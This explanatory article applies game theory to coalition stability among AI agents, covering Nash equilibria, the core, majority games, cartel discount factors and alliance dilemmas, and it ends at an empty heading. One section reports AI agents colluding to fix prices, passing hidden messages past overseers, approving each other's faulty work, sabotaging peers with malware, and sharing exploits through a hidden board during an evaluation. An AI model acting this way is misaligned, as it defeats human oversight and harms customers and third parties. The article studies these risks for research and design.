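# What prevents stable coalitions from forming among AI agents

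## What is a stable coalition, and why would anyone want to prevent one?

A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate their actions for the group's gain. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it has covered coalitions since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. The usual examples are firms, voters and states. Computer scientists have long applied the same mathematics to software agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They now also apply it to LLM agents, which use a large language model to choose actions and often have tools and a memory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that such agents will soon interact more in shared codebases and in markets. Whether groups of them hold together matters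 to anyone who relies on the agents to compete, share work or check one another.

Game theorists use "gain" and "prefer" to refer to numbers such as profit, without claiming that agents have an inner life.

### Three pricing agents

Suppose three companies sell the same bottled water on one website, and each has a software agent set its price. Let N = {A, B, C} be the set of agents. Each bottle costs the company 1 dollar, and the agent can charge either 2 or 3 dollars. Every day, 120 customers each buy one bottle at the lowest price available, dividing evenly among sellers who tie. An agent's payoff is the number its designers want it to increase, which here is its company's daily profit. Let uᵢ(s) be agent i's payoff when s is the list of all three prices. If all three agents charge 3 dollars, each sells 40 bottles at a profit of 2 dollars each, for a payoff of 80. If all three charge 2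 dollars, each gets a payoff of 40.

A coalition is a subset S ⊆ N whose members coordinate. When all three agree on 3 dollars, the coalition is all of N, which game theorists call the grand coalition. The agreement is also collusion, which means coordination that harms outsiders or breaks the agents' rules. Members gain and outsiders lose when U(s′) > U(s) and W(s′) < W(s), where s is what the agents would do independently, s′ is what they do together, U is the total of the members' payoffs and W is the total of the outsiders'. The cartel earns 120 dollars a day more than it would at the low price, and the customers pay that much more.

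The agreement has an obvious weakness. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

where s₋ᵢ stands for what everybody else does. Three prices of 3 dollars fail this test. If A alone drops to 2, it takes all 120 customers and earns 120 instead of 80. If one rival has already cut its price, cutting brings A 60 and holding firm brings nothing; if both have, the figures are 40 and nothing. Charging 2 dollars is better for A in every case, and the same goes for B and C, so the only equilibrium has everyone at the low price, earning half of what the cartel would have paid. This is a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting and all do worse when everyone defects. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points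 in N-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. Coalitions come with no such guarantee.

Agreements that the parties can enforce, say by contract, need a different test. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, separates non-cooperative game theory, where individual players reach agreements only if those agreements enforce themselves, from cooperative game theory, where the actors are whole coalitions and the analyst takes as given what each can obtain. Write v(S) for the total that coalition S can secure by its own efforts. Serrano's model assumes that outsiders cannot reduce this total. In a price war they plainly can, so let v(S) be the profit that S can be sure of whatever the outsiders charge: 40 for a lone agent, 80 for a pair, 240 for all three. The core is the set of ways to share a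 total gain that no group of players could improve on by acting alone:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S ⊆ N,

where x(S) adds up the shares of the members of S. An even split of 80 each is in the core. So is a lopsided split of 160, 40 and 40, if the companies can pay one another.

The cartel's even split is therefore in the core, although the prices behind it are not an equilibrium. The two tests make different assumptions about the other agents. The equilibrium test assumes that B and C keep their prices at 3 dollars when A cuts its own. In the core test, A leaves the agreement, and B and C can respond in any way they choose. A stable coalition has to survive both kinds of departure, so that no member, and no group that could form instead, gains by breaking it up.

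Sometimes the question is who joins whom, and the sharing of money hardly comes into it. Suppose the agents may pool their sales data, each belongs to exactly one pool, and each ranks the pools it could be in. Call the division into pools π, and let π(i) be the pool that contains agent i. The division is a Nash-stable partition if no single agent prefers to move to another group, or to go off alone:

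π(i) ≿ᵢ C ∪ {i} for every agent i and every C in π, and also for C = ∅,

where ≿ᵢ means "is at least as good for i as". In the vocabulary of *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024), a move by one agent that makes that agent better off is a Nash deviation. The mover needs nobody's permission, and this has some odd consequences. If A and B do well together and C's messy data would spoil their pool, C may still want to join, so the partition is not Nash-stable even though no group would want to break it up. Or suppose a pool of two costs more than it yields while a pool of three pays everybody. Three agents on their own are then Nash-stable, since joining one other agent is a loss, and yet all three would gain by moving at once. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply these definitions to LLM agents and note that stability against single movers and stability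 against groups are generally incomparable. They also define a weaker notion, individual stability, which in effect gives the receiving group a veto.

### Three meanings of "not stable"

People who call alliances among AI agents unstable may mean any of three things. The first is that no stable grouping exists, because however the agents divide into groups and share the proceeds, some of them could do better by regrouping. The second is that a grouping exists but its members gain by leaving. The third is that the population's behaviour never settles over time. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others.

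Suppose the website offers a banner worth 120 dollars a day to any two sellers who apply together. No grouping is stable, because the seller left out can always offer one of the pair a better deal. Serrano uses a game of this form, the three-player majority game, to illustrate an empty core. Nobody gains by leaving a pair alone, because a lone seller gets nothing. Sellers can still stop switching partners even though no grouping is stable. If applications close at noon and the winners hold the banner for a year, some pair will keep it for that year, even though a rival offer could have upset their deal just before noon.

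In the water cartel, by contrast, an even split lies in the core, but each member gains by undercutting. Once they have all undercut, the price stops falling at 2 dollars and no coalition remains. Simulated learners reach a similar outcome. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* (2016) paired agents in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Some learned by melioration, drifting towards whichever option had given the higher average reward, and others by the Roth-Erev model, another simple reward-learning rule. In the 1,000th round, pairs of both kinds were mostly at mutual defection. The melioration learners deviated from it about as often as expected from their built-in random exploration, so they had settled without forming an alliance.

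A cartel can last even if its prices keep changing. In an invented example, each company deposits 100 dollars with a third party, which keeps the money if that company's agent undercuts the others. The agents charge 3 dollars for six days of each week and 2 dollars on the seventh, so that the site looks competitive. Undercutting on a 3-dollar day would earn a company an extra 40 dollars but lose it the 100-dollar deposit, so nobody leaves. Prices can also spiral without any alliance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing bots on Amazon that in 2011 kept adjusting to each other's prices until both were asking 24 million dollars for a biology textbook.

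The invented cartel is at rest in a sense, because the rule behind its prices stays the same. Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents that do not adapt, whose actions vary over time under fixed strategies, from agents that do, whose strategies vary as well. The claim that behaviour never comes to rest is stronger when it concerns strategies, as it does in evolutionary models such as replicator dynamics. In these equations, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

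These differences matter to anyone trying to prevent a coalition. An enforceable contract would stabilize the water cartel, which lacks only a way to stop undercutting. The prospect of a contract would help the banner applicants much less, because they can keep outbidding one another until somebody signs. A regulator who treated changing prices as a sign of competition would wrongly clear the cartel with the weekly sale.

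### Wanted cooperation and collusion

None of these definitions separates good coalitions from bad ones. If the three companies shared a delivery van instead of charging the same price, v(S) could take the same values, 40, 80 and 240, and the core would be identical. Whether a coalition is good or bad depends on what people outside the group want from it.

Hammond and colleagues build their classification of multi-agent failures on this point. Where people want the agents to cooperate and the agents have the same objective, a failure to cooperate is miscoordination. Where people want cooperation and the agents' objectives only partly overlap, the failure is conflict. Collusion is cooperation that happens where people do not want it, as in a market. (Agents with directly opposed objectives cannot fail to cooperate in this sense, since one can gain only what another loses.)

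Miscoordination can be mundane. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. On the same road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Conflict covers any outcome that could be changed to help some agent without hurting the others, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert one shared codebase into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage.

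The remedy in cases like these is to strengthen coalitions. A team that divides a large task among its members needs each of them to stay in its role. Users of a common-pool resource, a limited resource where one user's take leaves less for the others, need an agreement to limit their use that holds even when they are tempted to break it. A designer who made every alliance impossible would also prevent these two kinds of cooperation.

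One reason to prevent stable coalitions is that they can fix prices. German petrol stations widely adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017, and in markets with two sellers adoption raised margins by 28 per cent, according to figures that Hammond and colleagues cite. That evidence is indirect, because economists inferred collusion from the margins. With LLM agents, researchers can often read the agreement itself. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes simulated auctions in which agents negotiated price floors, enforced them and took turns at the profitable trades, though no prompt had suggested it. In a simulated contest between vending machines, Claude formed a cartel and, as Futurism reported, the price of bottled water rose to 3 dollars. These simulations show that the models can form a cartel without instruction, but not how long one would last against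 real rivals.

A less familiar worry is that cooperation between agents could undermine safety checks. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to find faults in another, for instance by having a second agent review the first one's code. Hammond and colleagues point out that these schemes rely on the agents not cooperating. If two agents approve each other's faulty work, people will think it has been independently checked when it hasn't. Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to catch this. In one study they summarise, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 managed 18 per cent, and GPT-2 showed no such ability. All three models are now old, and the increase from older to newer models is more worrying than the figures themselves.

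Agents can also act jointly against users or third parties, and in 2026 some did. Anderson recounts that during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and shared exploits through a hidden message board made of filenames inside a compromised package manager. The UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories across separate evaluation runs. It is debatable whether the OpenAI agents formed a coalition in the strict sense, since each was trying to get the answers to its own test, although the shared exploits helped the others too. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for those evaluations, and Anderson suspects that the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident is poor evidence of how often such groups would form under ordinary supervision.

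Wanted and unwanted cooperation seem to draw on the same abilities. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents, taking tasks from a controlling agent, played an important part in making them defer to other agents. Training that deference away could produce agents that cling to their own goals, and the codebase experiment suggests what could happen then. A sensible designer would keep competitors and reviewers apart but leave work teams intact, rather than try to prevent every coalition.

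Designers can try to prevent stable coalitions in several ways. They can arrange payoffs so that someone can always offer a better deal, or increase what a member earns by betraying its partners. They can change how much agents depend on a shared resource, or keep changing the environment and the rules before an alliance has time to settle. They can also intervene on the agents directly by changing an agent's reward, replacing its partners or limiting what it remembers of them.

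## Can a game have no stable coalition at all?

Yes, a game with as few as three players can lack a stable coalition. The banner contest had none because the pairs that could form could together claim more than there was to share.

### Dividing a prize by majority vote

Let three players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. Two players can outvote the third and keep everything, so v(S) = 1 for every pair and also for all three together, while a player alone gets nothing. Call the shares x₁, x₂ and x₃. A division is in the core only if no pair can do better by itself, which means that each pair must already hold at least 1:

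x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding these conditions together counts every share twice and gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5. Only 1 is available to divide, so the core is empty.

Bargaining over such a prize can go round in circles. Suppose players 1 and 2 begin by splitting it equally:

| Current division | Rival pair | Rival offer | What the pair gains |
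|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 and 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 2 goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 3 from 0 to 0.4 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1 and 3 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 goes from 0 to 0.5, 3 from 0.4 to 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 and 2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 2 from 0 to 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 2 and 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 2 goes from 0.4 to 0.6, 3 from 0 to 0.4 |

Players 2 and 3 end by repeating the offer they made at the start, so the bargaining can continue for ever, although both members of the new pair gain at every step. (Evolving populations can cycle too, but there it is because strategies spread and die out.)

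Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* works out how much a pair must be able to secure before no division is stable. Suppose each pair can secure w by itself, while all three agents together still get 1. In a stable division, each pair must receive at least w. Adding the three conditions gives 2 ≥ 3w, so a stable division requires w ≤ 2/3. If w is 0.6, the division (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is stable because the pairs receive 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. If w is exactly 2/3, only the equal split is stable. If w is 0.7, no division is stable, because even the equal split gives each pair only 2/3.

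When w = 0.7, three players working together produce 0.3 more than a pair and a loner would, so everyone could be better off in the full group than in any smaller one. Yet however they share the proceeds, some pair would do better by leaving. Stability depends on how much a subgroup can get on its own compared with what the whole group makes, so making cooperation more productive helps only if it does not also make the pairs more productive.

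A voting rule can change how much a pair can secure. If the three players need unanimity, a pair secures nothing and every division is in the core. *The Core*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example with four parties and 100 million dollars. When the rule requires an 80 per cent majority, no group can win without both A and B, and any division of the money between those two is in the core. C and D get nothing and cannot change that. In all-or-nothing voting games of this kind, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto, so a veto makes a stable division possible but lets its holders keep the whole prize.

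### The general condition

In the early 1960s, Olga Bondareva found the exact condition for a core to exist, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, found it independently. To state it, suppose each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it could belong to. A coalition can run for a third of the time, for example, only if every member gives it a third of their time, and it then earns a third of its worth. The core contains at least one division if and only if no such timetable earns more in total than all the players earn by working together full time. A game that meets this condition is called balanced.

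In the majority game, each player can spend half its time in each of its two possible pairs. Each of the three pairs then runs for half the time, and together they earn 3 × ½ × w = 1.5w, which is more than 1 when w exceeds 2/3.

One half of the proof takes a single line. Write δ(S) for the fraction of time that coalition S runs. If a division x is in the core, then

Σ δ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ δ(S)x(S) = Σ xᵢ = v(N).

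The inequality holds because each coalition's members already receive at least what the coalition could earn. The next step holds because each player's fractions add up to 1, so the sum counts each player's share exactly once. The converse, that a balanced game always has a core, takes a longer geometrical argument, which Ray also gives. There are infinitely many timetables, but only a finite list of minimal ones needs checking, so a computer can determine whether a game with a small group of agents has a core.

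When the agents are interchangeable, the test is simpler still. Ray shows that the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group earns more per head than the whole group. Suppose each job takes two agents and pays 1, and there are plenty of jobs. A hundred agents can do fifty jobs and take 0.5 each, which no subgroup can beat. With one more identical agent, the group still does only fifty jobs and earns about 0.495 per head, while any pair that breaks away gets 0.5 each. The agent left without a partner can always offer somebody a better deal, so the arrangement that was stable with a hundred agents no longer is.

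The timetable test also works for unequal agents. Suppose a coordinating agent can secure z with any one of three workers, the three workers can also secure z without it, and all four together earn 1. If the coordinator spends a third of its time with each worker, and the workers spend their remaining two-thirds as a trio, the timetable earns (3 × ⅓ + ⅔)z, or 5z/3. This exceeds 1 when z is above 0.6, so the core is then empty. At exactly 0.6, the only division in the core gives the coordinator 0.4 and each worker 0.2. The coordinator needs just one partner, but the workers' ability to do without it limits what it can keep.

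### Circular preferences over partners

Stability can also fail when there is no prize to divide and agents care only about whom they work with. Take three agents with these rankings, where ≻ means "is better than":

- Agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ alone ≻ all three together
- Agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ alone ≻ all three together
- Agent 3: {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ alone ≻ all three together

If agents 1 and 2 pair up, 2 would rather be with 3, who is alone and would accept. Once 2 and 3 are together, 3 would rather be with 1, who is now free. Then 1 leaves 3 for 2, and the original pair is back. Staying apart is also unstable, because any two agents would gain by pairing. So is a group of all three, because every agent would rather leave it.

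In this example, each move is made by a single agent, benefits that agent and is welcomed by its new partner. There is therefore no Nash-stable partition, and giving the receiving group a veto would not create a stable one. A small change in the rankings would create a stable partition. If agent 3 preferred 2 to 1, agents 2 and 3 would be each other's first choice, so they would stay together and agent 1 would remain alone.

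*Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) generalizes this observation by showing that a stable grouping exists if every set of agents contains some group that all its members consider the best available within that set. Such a group can form first, since none of its members would prefer to be elsewhere. The remaining agents then contain another such group, and so on until everyone has a place. Some other natural restrictions on preferences are too weak to guarantee a stable grouping, such as requiring that agents care only about the size of their group, or that an agent's value for a group is the sum of its values for the other members.

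Circular preferences require agents to disagree about who is a good partner. If all three agents ranked partners by the same benchmark score and wanted only pairs, the two with the highest scores would choose each other and form a stable pair. A cycle is more likely among specialists, such as when a programmer most needs a tester, the tester most needs a data supplier, and the data supplier most needs the programmer.

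### How coalitions form without a core

Players can still reach an agreement when the core is empty, as two of the sellers would once applications for the banner closed.

Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied a bargaining game that ends with the first accepted agreement. One player proposes a coalition and a division of its proceeds. The players named in the proposal respond in turn, and one who refuses becomes the next proposer. If they all accept, the coalition forms and anyone outside it gets nothing. Moldovanu looked for agreements that survive any joint deviation in which the deviating players would not go on to betray one another. If the core is empty, only a pair can form, and the terms are the same for every pair. In the majority game, each member of the pair gets half, because a player offered less can refuse, become the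 proposer and get half in a coalition with the third player.

A game with no stable coalition can still have a quite predictable outcome, in which two players split the payoff evenly and the third gets nothing. The theory does not predict which player will be left out. It assumes that players follow the same plan each time they face the same offer, and Moldovanu notes that a far wider range of results is possible without this assumption.

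Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed a different answer in 1944. They gave up the search for a single division that nobody could improve on, and looked for a set of divisions that support one another. A stable set has two properties. No division in the set gives any coalition a reason to switch to another one in the set, and for every division outside the set, some coalition could do better by moving to one inside it. One stable set of the majority game is

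{(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½)}.

Moving from one of these divisions to another benefits only one player, who cannot make the change alone. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than a half, and those two can agree to share equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a standard of behaviour, which here is the custom that two players pair off and split evenly. The difficulty is that the same game has many other stable sets, including some that permanently discriminate against one player. In these, that player receives a fixed amount below a half, and the other two divide the rest in any way they like.

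Ray, following earlier critics, raises a deeper objection to ignoring rival offers, such as (0, 0.6, 0.4), that somebody would overturn. A player may want to make such an offer anyway if it expects to do well when the bargaining is over. In the table above, player 3 starts with nothing, makes an offer to player 2, then leaves player 2 for player 1 and ends up with 0.5. Player 2, who accepted the offer for an extra 0.1, has lost everything after two moves. If player 2 could think two moves ahead, it might well refuse, and the original pair would stay together. The cycle thus depends on players who look only at the next step. Chander later defined a stable set for players who consider whole chains of moves, and proved that one exists for every three-player game in which merging never makes groups worse off, including games with an empty core.

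A rival offer is much less of a threat if the player it would exclude can match it. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler based another solution, the bargaining set, on this idea. Suppose that all three players hold a third, and player 1 proposes to exclude player 3 by offering player 2 a half. Player 3 can offer player 2 the same half and still keep more than a third. A threat that the excluded player can always counter may not be worth making, and the equal three-way split is the only division of the majority prize where every such threat can be countered. That division is not in the core, and Moldovanu's players would not agree on it either. When the core is empty, the outcome depends on how the players bargain and how far ahead they look.

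The model can include bargaining costs without any new theory. If forming a rival pair costs its members k in total, the pair secures only 1 − k, and the threshold of 2/3 applies to that figure. The equal three-way split is therefore stable once k reaches a third of the prize. An existing pair that splits evenly is harder to protect. The excluded player and one member of the pair hold only 0.5 between them, so they could gain up to 0.5 by joining forces, and only a cost of at least that size would stop them. A contract that fines a deserter 0.5 would also stop them. These are large amounts, and software agents can exchange offers at almost no cost, so any alliance they form in a game like this probably needs a deadline or an enforceable contract to last.

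If v(S) is calculated by assuming that outsiders will do their worst, as it was for the water cartel, the core can also make an alliance look more stable than it is. Ray points out that outsiders have no obvious reason to do so. If two firms compete over how much to produce, for example, each can flood the market and drive the other's profit to zero. A worst-case calculation therefore treats a deal that gives one firm almost nothing as stable, even though that firm would do better by ending the talks and competing as usual.

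### LLM agents choosing groups

Guo and colleagues tested whether LLM agents reach a Nash-stable partition. They gave each agent scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's score in each skill is its best member's score, and the group's value is the average of its three scores minus a coordination penalty of 0.15k^1.3, where k is the number of agents in the group. The members share this value equally.

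An example in the paper shows that such a game can lack a Nash-stable partition even with only two agents. The game has a single skill, in which H scores 1 and L scores 0.4. Alone, H gets 0.85 and L gets 0.25. Together they produce 0.63, or about 0.32 each. L therefore wants to join H whenever they are apart, and H wants to leave whenever they are together. This is a milder failure than circular preferences, because if L needed H's permission to join, H would refuse and the two would stay apart.

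Guo and colleagues proved that a Nash-stable partition does exist under four assumptions:

- An agent's payoffs in any two groups are either equal or differ by at least some minimum gap, δ.
- Whenever an agent gains by moving, the total value of all the groups rises too.
- Replacing a member with an agent at least as good at everything never lowers a group's value.
- Agents judge payoffs accurately enough that their margin of error is below δ/2.

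The guarantee depends mainly on the second assumption, that every move raises the total. If it holds, the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement, and since there are only so many ways to divide them, they must eventually stop moving. H and L violate this assumption because the total falls from 1.10 to 0.63 when L joins. The models in the experiment violated the fourth assumption. Guo and colleagues estimated their margins of error at 0.14 to 0.22, well above half the minimum gap, which was about 0.04, so the guarantee did not cover them.

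In the experiment, six agents regrouped one move at a time until none wanted to move. An episode counted as unstable if this had not happened after 30 rounds. When asked directly which group they preferred, the agents reached stability in 41.8 per cent of episodes. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent. A more detailed prompt, which had them compare the members' skills, estimate each group's performance and weigh the coordination costs before choosing, raised it to 73.2 per cent. Each of these figures comes from 400 of the study's 2,400 episodes, half of which tested other methods, though no whole number of episodes out of 400 gives 58.4 per cent. With the detailed prompt, stability was 82.3 per cent among four agents and 57.2 per cent among ten.

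The remaining 26.8 per cent should not be read as games with no stable grouping, because inconsistent answers can also make groups unstable. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the difference between prompts to consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Consistency rose from 0.64 with the direct question to 0.86 with the detailed prompt. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group because its stated preference kept changing. A better prompt might end this kind of cycle, but no prompt could do so in the majority game, which has no core.

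By the study's own formula, each of the six agents earns at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in a pair, and larger groups pay even less. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore the one in which every agent works alone. Yet the agents formed groups of 2.1 members on average. The study judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2 per cent measures how often they said they were content. In many of those episodes, they would have earned more by leaving their groups.

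Guo and colleagues also used 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which were several generations out of date by late 2026. They expect newer models to be more consistent and so to settle more often, but they did not test any.

Overlapping skills can also make working alone attractive in real teams. According to a classical theorem, the core is never empty if an agent adds more to a group the larger the group is. Eslami (2026) argues in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* that this result does not carry over to LLM agents with overlapping skills, because each extra agent tends to add less. In Eslami's simulation with synthetic agents, a rule that added members only while each addition brought a net benefit chose about two out of eight and achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 38.8 per cent when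 all eight were used.

The core can be empty because agents do better alone. If two agents with the same skills earn 1 each alone and 1.5 together, no division of the 1.5 gives both at least 1, so the core is empty. But neither has a reason to team up, so they can stay apart indefinitely. The majority game is unstable because its players need a partner and another one is always available.

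## Why do self-interested agents break alliances that would pay them?

An agent breaks a profitable alliance when cheating once earns it more than staying loyal would earn it later. In the water cartel, an agent that undercuts the others earns 120 dollars that day instead of 80. But the agents set prices daily, so the others can respond the next day. Without a contract, the alliance lasts only if each agent expects to lose more from that response than the 40 dollars it would gain by undercutting.

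### How much the future has to count

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar in the round after that is worth 81 cents.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the weight that a cartel needs. Suppose n identical sellers can make a monopoly profit of π each round and share it equally. A seller that cuts its price very slightly wins every customer and earns almost the whole of π, once. The others then drop their prices to cost for good, and nobody makes a profit again. Staying loyal is worth

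π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = (π/n) × 1/(1 − δ),

while cheating is worth π. Loyalty pays at least as well when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to hold a cartel together. The minimum rises to 0.67 for three sellers and 0.8 for five, because each member of a larger cartel has a smaller share to lose and more of its partners' customers to take.

In the water cartel, open competition still leaves each agent 40 dollars a day, so the sum comes out differently. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a more general condition:

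δ ≥ (cheating payoff − collusive payoff) / (cheating payoff − competitive payoff).

For the water sellers, this threshold is (120 − 80)/(120 − 40), or 0.5. They need less patience than the three sellers above because an agent that undercuts gives up half its margin. Each seller's own discount factor must meet the threshold, so one impatient member is enough to break the alliance.

If the discount factor δ reflected only interest, almost any cartel could hold together. With daily pricing and an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, about 7,300 sellers could collude under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula. Nobody expects to find a cartel of that size, so impatience is probably not the main reason alliances break. More plausible reasons are that the members may not meet again or can't see who cheated.

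Alliances are also harder to sustain when agents meet less often. Two sellers who compete only every fourth round need a discount factor of 0.84 to keep colluding, instead of the 0.5 they would need if they competed every round, because punishment arrives later. The US government has used this to discourage collusion among suppliers by buying vaccines in bulk, which increases the gain from undercutting on each contract and delays the next one. Software agents that reprice every minute can sustain collusion more easily, since a rival can answer a price cut before the seller who made it has earned much from it.

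### When the situation may change

Now suppose that in each round there is a chance q that the situation changes and the agreement ends. A new competitor might arrive, for example, or a company might replace its agent. The next round's share is worth having only if the agreement survives, which happens with probability 1 − q, so every δ in the sum becomes δ(1 − q). The condition is then

δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

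Let q be the chance that an agreement ends in any given round even if nobody cheats. Five sellers with a discount factor δ of 0.9 need 1 − q to be at least 0.8/0.9, so they stop cooperating once q exceeds about 0.11. At that level, an agreement would last nine rounds on average without cheating. Two equally patient sellers can cooperate with q as high as 0.44, while ten can cooperate only if q is zero. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the two-seller version for a market in which an outsider's invention may wipe out both firms.

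The change can have this effect without ruining anyone. In another version of the model, one of the two sellers makes the invention and profits from it, and the threshold is the same. The change weakens the agreement because earnings after it do not depend on who cheated before it. It would do much less damage if the partners could still identify and punish a cheat in the new conditions.

Milder changes can also strain an alliance. If demand swings at random between half and one and a half times its normal level, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to sustain their alliance. The temptation to cheat is strongest in a boom, because the immediate gain is larger than usual while the expected future profits at risk are only average.

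An alliance is harder to sustain when its members know the end date than when the end date is random. In the last round, cheating can't be punished later, so every agent cheats. Because cooperating in the round before can't change that, the agents cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A cartel of perfectly rational agents who all knew the end date would therefore collapse in the first round.

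### What the condition assumes

The formula assumes that agents look ahead, that they notice cheating and that the threat of punishment is credible. Each assumption can fail.

Cheating can be hard to notice when each seller sees only its own sales. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which demand sometimes vanishes for a round, so a seller with no customers cannot tell whether a partner cheated or there was no demand. Cheating would go unpunished if the partners ignored every round without sales, so they have to start a price war after any such round, even though nobody cheats in this equilibrium. With a 20 per cent chance of no demand, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to sustain the cartel, and above 50 per cent no amount of patience is enough. These price wars hold the cartel together by deterring cheating, though an observer could easily mistake them for its end.

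Punishment deters cheating only if it hurts the cheat and the other members find it worth carrying out. When sellers who agreed to keep prices high punish a cheat by returning to competitive prices, no seller gains by raising its price alone, so each has a reason to continue the punishment. But they would all earn more if they forgave the cheat and restored the agreement, and a seller that expects forgiveness has little reason to keep to the agreement.

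Even when every assumption holds, the condition shows only that an agreement can last. Charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are, and the theory does not predict which of the two they will reach. Agents that learn by trial and error may never find the profitable equilibrium.

### The alliance dilemma

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the others lose, so the players as a group gain nothing by cooperating. Two out of three players can still gain at the third's expense, but they may first have to solve a problem between themselves.

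In a three-player game, fixing one player's behaviour leaves a two-player game between the other two. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. This two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, and there is at least one of two temptations to defect, which Hughes and colleagues call greed and fear. Greed means that T > R, so exploiting a partner beats cooperating with it. Fear means that P > S, so defecting together is better than being the only cooperator. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that arises between two players when the third player's behaviour is fixed.

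Researchers generated 1,000 random three-player games to see how common such dilemmas are. In each game, the players choose 0 or 1, and their payoffs add up to 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets a third. Otherwise, the player who chooses differently from the other two gets a randomly set amount. The researchers tried eleven fixed behaviours for the third player, from always choosing 0 to always choosing 1, and found an alliance dilemma in 54 per cent of the games. The dilemma is therefore not rare in these games, but they are about the smallest in which it can occur, so the result is weak evidence of how often it occurs in markets.

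Two of the games have simple rules. In Matching, a player whose choice differs from the other two loses and gets nothing, while they get half each. In Odd One Out, that player wins everything. Suppose player C always chooses 0:

| Choices of A and B | Matching: A, B | Odd One Out: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0, like C | ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓ |
| A chooses 1, B chooses 0 | 0, ½ | 1, 0 |
| A chooses 0, B chooses 1 | ½, 0 | 0, 1 |
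| Both choose 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

In Matching, A and B do best by both choosing 1, which leaves C with nothing. Fear makes this alliance hard to start, because a player who chooses 1 alone gets nothing. Once both have chosen 1, neither gains by switching back. In Odd One Out, the obstacle is greed. A and B can each get a third by both choosing 0. Either would rather choose 1 and take everything, but if both try it, C wins.

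Hughes and colleagues trained learners on these games by policy gradient, a method that repeatedly shifts an agent's probabilities a little towards whatever raises its own expected payoff. A short calculation shows why this misses the alliance. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B choose 1. In Matching, A's expected payoff is

ab/2 + (1 − a)b/2 + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3,

and its slope with respect to a is −(1 − b)/3. The slope is negative unless B already chooses 1 every time, so learning pushes A towards 0. The same holds for B, and both end up with a third instead of a half. In Odd One Out the slope is 2(1 − b)/3, which is positive, so both learners drift towards choosing 1 and end with nothing. They could have had 3/8 each by choosing 0 three-quarters of the time at random, or half each by taking turns to win.

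Neither slope contains a term for how A's behaviour might change B's. Each learner improves its reply to its partner's current behaviour, and together the two replies lead them away from the alliance.

### Contracts between learning agents

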